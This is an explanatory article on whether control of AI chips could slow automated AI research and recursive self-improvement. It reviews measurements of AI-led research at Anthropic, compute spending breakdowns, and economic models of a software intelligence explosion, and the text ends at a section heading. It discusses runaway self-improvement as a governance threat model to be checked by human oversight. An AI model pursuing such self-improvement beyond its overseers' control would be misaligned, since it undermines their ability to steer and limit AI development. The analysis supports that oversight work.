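# Can control of computing hardware limit automated AI research?

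## Why look to computing hardware to control automated AI research?

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the research and engineering needed to improve AI systems. A language model working as an agent writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next, so it can take over much of what a research engineer at an AI company used to do by hand. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that the trend leads there "given enough compute" (computing power).

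People who want to slow or supervise automated AI research have turned to hardware. The research is software and needs no rare material, but it runs on large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make and which sit in buildings that are hard to hide. If the research cannot be done without the chips, whoever controls them has some control over the research.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

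In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. The company expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. The figure that made the news was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

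According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the post, Anthropic graded the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The share of work that AI led was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was graded "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. A company's own model grading its own share of the work is weak evidence for the exact level. The jump since February may reflect only a modest improvement,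 because a small gain can move a lot of work across a threshold at once when most of it already sits just below.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check. METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks at the company looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports wide uncertainty in this estimate. The main benchmark gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

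METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, mostly by helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot rework the estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

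### A substitute for a scarce material

Governments trying to limit earlier hazardous technologies could often control a necessary substance, such as fissile material for nuclear weapons or precursor chemicals for chemical weapons. Even a state that knew how to build a nuclear bomb still had to get the uranium or plutonium. Automated AI research instead depends on data, algorithms, trained models, skilled people and compute, most of which are very hard to withhold from anyone.

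Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), a group of nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, give the standard statement of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that data and algorithms are very easy to copy, so taking down a paper achieves little once someone has downloaded it. They cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Trained models are also easy to copy. People are harder to copy, but talent is difficult to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control where researchers work and what they think about.

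A chip has finite throughput, and while one party is using that capacity, nobody else can. A thief can copy an AI model's files in an afternoon, but each copy needs chips to run, so the supply of chips limits how many AI systems can do research at once.

This technology has no scarce material to control, so hardware is the substitute chokepoint. Controls on chips are more likely to disrupt other activity than controls on weapons-grade uranium, which has few peaceful uses, because the chips that run research agents also run search engines, translation and chatbots. A control on chips has to limit the research while leaving most of these other uses alone.

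### The kinds of compute and where it comes from

An AI developer divides its compute between R&D and serving customers. R&D compute consists of experiment compute, for trial runs that test ideas; research inference, for running the AI systems that do the research; and training compute, for the final training run of a model that the developer releases. "Inference" means running a model after it has been trained. Sastry and colleagues cite older industry estimates that inference made up 80 to 90% of the workload at Nvidia and at Amazon's cloud business, in years when inference was almost entirely for serving customers. With automated research, inference can also be R&D, since the same model on the same chips can serve customers at one time and work on its own successor at another.

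METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers all R&D compute and reaches a different conclusion. Researchers, human or artificial, supply ideas and code, and compute runs the tests, so each limits how useful the other can be. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute. Counting that increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half, which in Tadepalli's view favors regulation that restricts R&D compute. Because the argument starts from an incentive, its strength depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its R&D compute. If the argument holds, a regulator who monitors only the final training runs would miss much of what drives progress.

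Compute is also measured in two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations a computer has performed, and FLOP/s is the rate at which it performs them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. It required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and on clusters (groups of chips that work as a single system) capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. One H100 runs at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training, so a cluster at the threshold is equivalent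 to about 100,000 H100s.

AI hardware passes through several industries before it reaches a developer. The first makes the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes them. Chip factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, use such machines to make AI chips designed by Nvidia and a few other firms. Data center operators then connect thousands of these chips and supply the power and cooling. Google, Meta and Amazon own their data centers, while most other AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies. A government could in principle intervene at any stage, from the sale of a chipmaking machine to the rental of computing capacity.

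### Six tests for compute as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that an activity cannot do without and that few parties supply, so that controlling the input controls the activity. For compute to be a chokepoint that a government could actually use against automated research, it has to pass six tests:

1. Detectability: outsiders can find the hardware.
2. Excludability: someone can deny a given party the use of it.
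3. Quantifiability: outsiders can measure how much of it a party has or uses.
4. Supply concentration: so few firms make it that a control on them is a control on the supply.
5. Necessity: automated research cannot get far without large amounts of it.
6. Durability: the need for large amounts lasts for years, whatever happens to algorithms and chips.

Sastry and colleagues claim that compute has the first four properties. They argue that these properties would let governments see who is developing what, steer resources between uses, and enforce rules. One use they consider is changing the overall pace of AI progress, though not all of them endorse it.

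The argument that AI hardware is detectable rests on the size of the data centers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper, Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Only about 140 data centers were above 100 megawatts in 2023, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 in one of that size. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site and, more seriously, that finding one does not reveal what its computers are doing. That is a large gap for automated research, because a data center running research agents looks, from outside, much like one serving customers.

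Whoever holds the chips can easily exclude others by cutting the power or the network connection, and a cloud company can turn a customer away. A hacker who gets in loses access once the owner notices. But the leading developers already own their chips or have contracts for them, so excluding them from research would take a legal order to the developer or its cloud provider. Such an order could be enforced through control of the hardware, but a court or government would first have to issue it.

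Computing hardware is easier to measure than talent, because inspectors can count chips and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. But a chip count doesn't show what the chips are used for. A thousand trial runs of 10^23 FLOP each use as much compute as one training run of 10^26 FLOP, yet each trial run is far below the general reporting threshold in the executive order. A rule aimed at research would need to add up many small jobs and distinguish them from ordinary business use.

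Sastry and colleagues stress that the supply chain is inelastic as well as concentrated, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when demand does. In 2024, even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. A buyer refused by the main suppliers has few alternatives in the short run. Over time, refusal may encourage rival suppliers, and the paper notes the worry that US export controls were speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips.

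The 2024 argument for controlling compute most needs new support for its claim that large amounts of compute are necessary. Sastry and colleagues show that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years. The price-performance of chips doubled only every two years or more, so developers must have kept buying more hardware. This is good evidence that frontier models need large amounts of compute, but weaker evidence that research does. On research, the paper remarks only that more compute lets researchers run more experiments, and one of its footnotes contains contrary evidence: the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as had been available before. Unlike those inventors, an automated laboratory also needs compute to run the researchers themselves,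 but whether that need is large enough to control is an empirical question. The answer also affects one of the paper's safeguards. To protect privacy and ordinary computing, Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale compute from any control, which is safe only if small machines cannot do the research that matters.

Durability is the least certain of the six. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI capability, and better chips deliver more operations for the same money. Sastry and colleagues list both trends among the limits of compute governance and advise governments to review periodically which hardware they control. They were considering improvements made by people. More efficient algorithms are one of the main goals of automated research, so any research that a limit still allowed would keep reducing the compute needed for the next round.

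## What does AI research use computing power for?

How much a limit on chips would hinder automated research depends on what the research uses them for. These uses are easiest to see by following one idea through a laboratory, such as a change in training method that might cut the compute needed for training by a tenth.

### From an idea to a released model

The quantities in this example are illustrative and rest on two rules of thumb. A language model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it reads or writes, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes. The chips are H100s, operating at 10% of their top speed when running a model and 25% when training one. Denain and Wu (2026) assume similar rates in *Final training runs account for a minority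 of R&D compute spending*.

AI agents first read earlier results, propose the change and write the code for it. This work is called research inference. Suppose the agents' model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and several agents working in parallel process a billion tokens, mostly by rereading the same files. That takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 560 hours on one chip.

The agents next do small test runs, which count as experiment compute. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 130 chip-hours. A single run is weak evidence, because results vary by chance and the new method may need different settings from the old one. Twenty runs would use about 2,700 chip-hours.

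Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the laboratory needs a larger run to confirm the result. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, that run uses a hundred times as much computing power as one small run, or about 13,000 chip-hours. Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling for this work. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", and much of it is reducing uncertainty before the company commits chips to a large run. Tests can be far larger than this one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that, among improvements that took significant resources to develop, the computing power required doubled each year.

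If the change passes testing, the developer combines it with many others in a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run within those ranges, with 60,000 chips for 120 days, would use about 170 million chip-hours, or about 13,000 times as many as the confirming run.

In this example, the agents account for only about 3% of the compute used before the final run. That share would rise to about a quarter if they read and wrote ten billion tokens instead of one billion.

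### How developers divide their compute

The first detailed breakdown for a frontier developer covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used figures from The Information and The New York Times, which listed expenses of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread its research costs over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. OpenAI has not disclosed how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two, giving about $5 billion for R&D compute, compared with roughly $2 billion for inference to serve customers.

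Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It counted only the runs that produced the released versions, not the test runs before them. The total was about $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it, since its 170 million chip-hours at $2 each cost about $350 million.

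The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and the two-year accounting period is a guess. But the conclusion that final runs took a small part of the money does not depend much on either. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall to 8%. Final runs would make up half of the $5 billion only if they had cost five times the estimate.

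The other $4.5 billion would buy about 2.2 billion chip-hours at $2 each, enough to code and test more than 130,000 ideas as in the example above. OpenAI is very unlikely to have tested that many, so much of the money probably went to larger experiments and other work. Denain and Wu's examples of other work are synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and models that a company trains but never releases. A large model kept for internal use would therefore fall outside the "final run" category, however much compute its training took.

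Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs:

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
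| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. For each model, Denain and Wu took the number of operations in the training run and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H800 chips, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilization and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35% for utilization in most training and $1.50 to $3 for the price. The same run costs almost five times as much under the worst combination as under the best.

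MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the company's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing them. Z.ai's total includes fees to outside compute providers but omits hardware that the company owns.

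Final runs' share of spending also differs from their share of operations performed. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging, while engineers tune a final run to keep them busy. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as other research, final runs that took a tenth of the spending would perform about 18% of the operations, still a minority. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for another case, the OLMo 3 family of models.

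If most R&D compute goes into finding out what works, a company that can copy the answer should need much less compute. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds. Either way, limiting compute for experiments would hinder a company that copies methods less than one that is looking for new ones.

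OpenAI has since divided its computing power more evenly between research and customers. Its spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says R&D took almost three quarters of that spending in 2024 and roughly half in 2025, with inference taking the rest. Half of the 2025 total is about $8 billion, so R&D spending grew by some 60% even as its share fell, and a limit on the research share alone would not have prevented that growth.

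Anthropic has used more of its compute for research. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, mostly on research and training. Its newest disclosure is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before it offered shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on R&D compute in six months, close to what OpenAI spent in all of 2024. A company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing, so the total is firmer evidence than leaked investor documents.

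Spending on compute is still growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

### The missing figure for research inference

None of these breakdowns shows how much compute developers use to run AI systems that do research. Epoch AI's method subtracts final runs from all R&D compute, so the remainder combines research inference with trial runs. This mattered little in 2024, when AI systems did a small part of the research, but it matters much more now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research.

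In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, reviewed the public evidence on each input to AI research. For the share of R&D spending that goes to research inference, they wrote "No data available." They want the figure because, in their model, research effort grows at the average rate of its three inputs (human researchers, experiment compute and research inference), weighted by spending. Suppose research inference grows tenfold in a year while the other two grow threefold. Research effort then grows about 3.2-fold if inference makes up 5% of spending throughout, and nearly fivefold if it makes up 40%. Without knowing the share, an outsider cannot tell a modest acceleration from a large one, even with good data on how fast the use of agents is rising.

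The available evidence on the use of agents is indirect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. That figure covers the whole company, including sales and legal work. It also doesn't show how many chips the agents used, because one server can handle requests from many agents at once and an agent often waits for a program to finish.

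Even a developer with full access to its own records would have to make judgment calls about how to classify its computing use. Part of training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Those attempts are inference, as are generating synthetic data and taking tests. On the chip, all of this looks much the same as an agent's research work, so the developer has to classify it by purpose.

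Anthropic has published measurements of where its own compute goes and described its methods so that other developers could use them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and a possible lever for slowing development. However, one company's figures cannot show how the rest of the industry uses compute, and competitors have a reason to keep theirs private. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, it said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A detailed research budget could well fit that description.

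### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, and the one for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors.

Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents and devotes half of them to research, leaving aside final runs and human staff. Of the 500,000 research chips, 100,000 run AI researchers and 400,000 run their experiments. The 20% share for AI researchers is an assumption, since nobody outside the companies knows the real one. If one "AI researcher" is whatever agent or team of agents a single chip can keep working around the clock, the developer has 100,000 AI researchers, each with four chips for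 experiments.

Now let running the model become ten times cheaper, with no change in its ability. Costs have been falling fast enough to make this a realistic case. Each AI researcher needs only a tenth of a chip, and the developer can respond in several ways:

- It can leave the division of chips alone. The same 100,000 chips now run a million AI researchers, but the experiments still have 400,000 chips, so each researcher's allowance falls from 4 chips to 0.4.
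- It can keep 100,000 AI researchers, who now need only 10,000 chips. The other 90,000 go to experiments, which grow by 22.5%.
- It can keep four experiment chips for every AI researcher. Each researcher then takes up 4.1 chips in all instead of 5, so the stock supports about 122,000 of them. Researchers and experiments both grow by 22%.

The developer could also use the computing power it saves for a larger and more capable model, which would give it better researchers instead of more of them.

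A million AI researchers would produce much less than ten times as much research as the original 100,000 if they had to wait to run experiments. Under Cunningham and colleagues' weighting, a tenfold increase in an input with a 20% share raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6. The time people need to read AI output might also limit research. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

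If every AI researcher needs a fixed amount of experiment compute, the gain from cheaper inference depends almost entirely on how the developer divided its chips beforehand:

| Share of research chips running AI researchers at the start | Growth in both researchers and experiments when running them becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.22 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |

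If inference uses 5% of the computing power, making it more efficient barely increases the research that the existing chips can support, because nearly all of them are already running experiments. If inference uses 80%, the same efficiency gain more than triples that research. A regulator who counted only hardware would see no change in either case.

Suppose that the regulator halves the developer's research stock to 250,000 chips just as running a model starts to take a tenth as much computing power. If the developer keeps the four experiment chips per AI researcher that it had under the original 20% share, it can support about 61,000 AI researchers, 39% fewer than before. If it instead keeps using 20% of its chips to run AI researchers, it can run 500,000 of them, five times the original number, but with half the experiment compute. This second allocation could slow its research or speed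 it up, depending on how far additional research labor can replace experiments.

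## How much would less compute slow automated research?

A limit on chips could delay automated AI research without preventing it from accelerating. AI systems might keep accelerating their own improvement with no new chips, but the same progress could still take several times longer on a smaller stock of chips. Debates about compute and automated research often merge the question of whether research could keep accelerating with the question of how much a limit would slow it. Both answers depend on how well research labor can replace experiments.

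### A model with two research inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a developer that improves its algorithms with experiment compute and research labor:

yearly increase in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, K is experiment compute, L is research labor and θ is a constant. F combines K and L into research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, ten times the effort produces about four times the progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and a constant effort raises efficiency by a smaller percentage each year.

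Research effort takes a form that economists often use for production:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight on compute is γ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, the formula is replaced by K^γ × L^(1−γ). If the weights are equal and a laboratory gets 100 times as much labor but no more experiment compute, research effort rises about 35-fold with a σ of 2.58, tenfold with a σ of 1, and slightly less than twofold with a σ of 0.5. With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labor could no more than double research effort, because the researchers would be waiting for experiments.

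The model counts AI researchers as part of labor, L. Once an AI system can do a human researcher's job, labor equals the human staff plus however many AI copies can run on the chips used for research inference. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which then look for better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu hold all compute fixed and work out when this loop makes efficiency grow explosively, meaning at an ever-rising percentage rate. The last column below applies their conditions to the median values in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which are 0.75 for φ, 0.6 for λ and equal weights on compute and labor.

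| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Left-hand side in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75 (no explosion) |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 1.05 (explosion, barely) |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35 (explosion) |

When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of experiment compute caps research effort. Research can then explode only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because it would mean that a human team of constant size could also have started an explosion. None of the three conditions includes the amount of compute, so in this model the size of the fixed stock does not affect whether research can explode.

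### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. A company that minimises its costs buys more of whatever becomes relatively cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, the company will use about six times as much experiment compute per employee if σ is 2.58, and the same amount if σ is zero.

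Their first estimate was indeed 2.58. On that figure labor can readily replace experiments, and explosive growth on fixed compute looks at least possible.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. They replaced raw experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

near-frontier experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

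The factor x is how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the largest one, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labor and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without adding near-frontier experiments.

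The same history gives both results because the price of compute and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if it could replace labor. But training runs grew so fast that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending toward experiments, which suggests they could not do without them.

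The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute over time, so they used one report about OpenAI's 2024 spending to assume that every company used a third as much compute for experiments as for training in every year. A constant error in that ratio would not bias the results, but a change in the ratio over time would. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the second estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed as compute got cheaper and training runs grew. The headcounts cover whole companies, including sales and operations, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

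Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. That is fair for near-frontier experiments, where the estimates run from −0.77 to 0.13. It is less so for raw compute, where they run from 0.89 to 2.77 and the lowest, which comes from a different way of calculating compute prices, falls below the threshold of 1. There is also a logical argument against using raw compute. If it were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

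Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that a developer give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

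### The case against a compute bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, approaches the problem from the other direction. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in the wider economy at between about 0.45 and 0.87. A sceptic can apply those values to AI research and calculate the fastest possible progress with unlimited AI researchers and no additional compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present speed:

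| σ | Maximum speed of algorithmic progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies a maximum of about six times. Davidson gives several reasons to distrust that comparison. The ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold in the data behind such estimates, while automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And they tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Reorganising might take a factory years but fast AI researchers only days or weeks.

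These are good reasons to put little weight on manufacturing data, but they don't settle the value for AI research. To narrow it down, Davidson considers what a laboratory could do with unlimited AI researchers, such as designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. From this and conversations with AI researchers, Davidson judges a maximum below ten times implausible and one below thirty times somewhat implausible. Nobody has seen such work done, so this is a judgment, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply insist on a low maximum.

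Another argument changes the model so that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. A more efficient algorithm lets researchers run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips. If efficiency gains apply equally to experiments and to AI researchers, both inputs grow together and neither limits the other. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the condition for explosive growth then becomes φ + λ > 1 at any value of σ, and the example values above satisfy it.

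A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter. Better algorithms make experiments and the largest training run more productive in the same proportion, so they don't change the number of near-frontier experiments. Forethought answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which would raise x in the formula. It also notes that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

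The historical answer is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, because at that elasticity no number of additional researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the elasticity stayed constant. Both positions can hold if researchers became better at extrapolating during that decade, but then the sceptic has to explain why automated researchers could not improve at it further.

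Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck has little effect while labor grows up to a thousandfold, but a large effect once labor has grown 100,000-fold. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. An explosion here means gains equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute, made within a year and without new hardware.

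A METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues gives some direct evidence of how much additional AI labor achieves. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human labor kept producing gains, at an estimated $2,500 for each additional 1% of speed. A million copies of an agent with that weakness would be worth much less than a million human researchers. However, the test covers only one optimization task with models from mid-2026, and better models may keep finding improvements for longer.

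### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by estimating how strong the loop is at present. They ask whether progress would accelerate with human staff and compute held constant. In their model it does if

return to research × research gain per point of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate the return to research as 1. They estimate the capability gain from efficiency using the relationship between training compute and index scores, in which multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

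Their estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when measured productivity gains from AI were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. The engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were increasing, so the latest models may add more per point.

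The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% is enough to pass. Their figure for research effort also leaves out the compute used to run AI models for research, such as coding agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If total research effort was growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23%. The calibration is reasonable evidence that acceleration on fixed compute had not begun by mid-2026, but it does not rule out that acceleration was close.

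*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that the calibration combines: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The paper shows that an explosion on fixed compute requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, progress comes to depend on the tasks that still need people, while improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

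Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability by how many times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and an explosion requires both numbers to exceed 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. It is based largely on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Capability is measured as the amount of research that would be possible with unlimited AI labor, and the estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. For this estimate, the paper uses METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

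Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew their inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The firmer results are that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and that knowing its rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

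The model omits experiment compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion. In the model, the number of chips running AI researchers does not affect whether an explosion happens, but it can greatly affect the speed. In the long run, if efficiency limits research more than the tasks that need people do, research output is proportional to the number of chips, so cutting the chips to a fifth cuts output to a fifth. If the tasks that need people are the main limit, the same cut eventually makes almost no difference.

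### A fivefold cut

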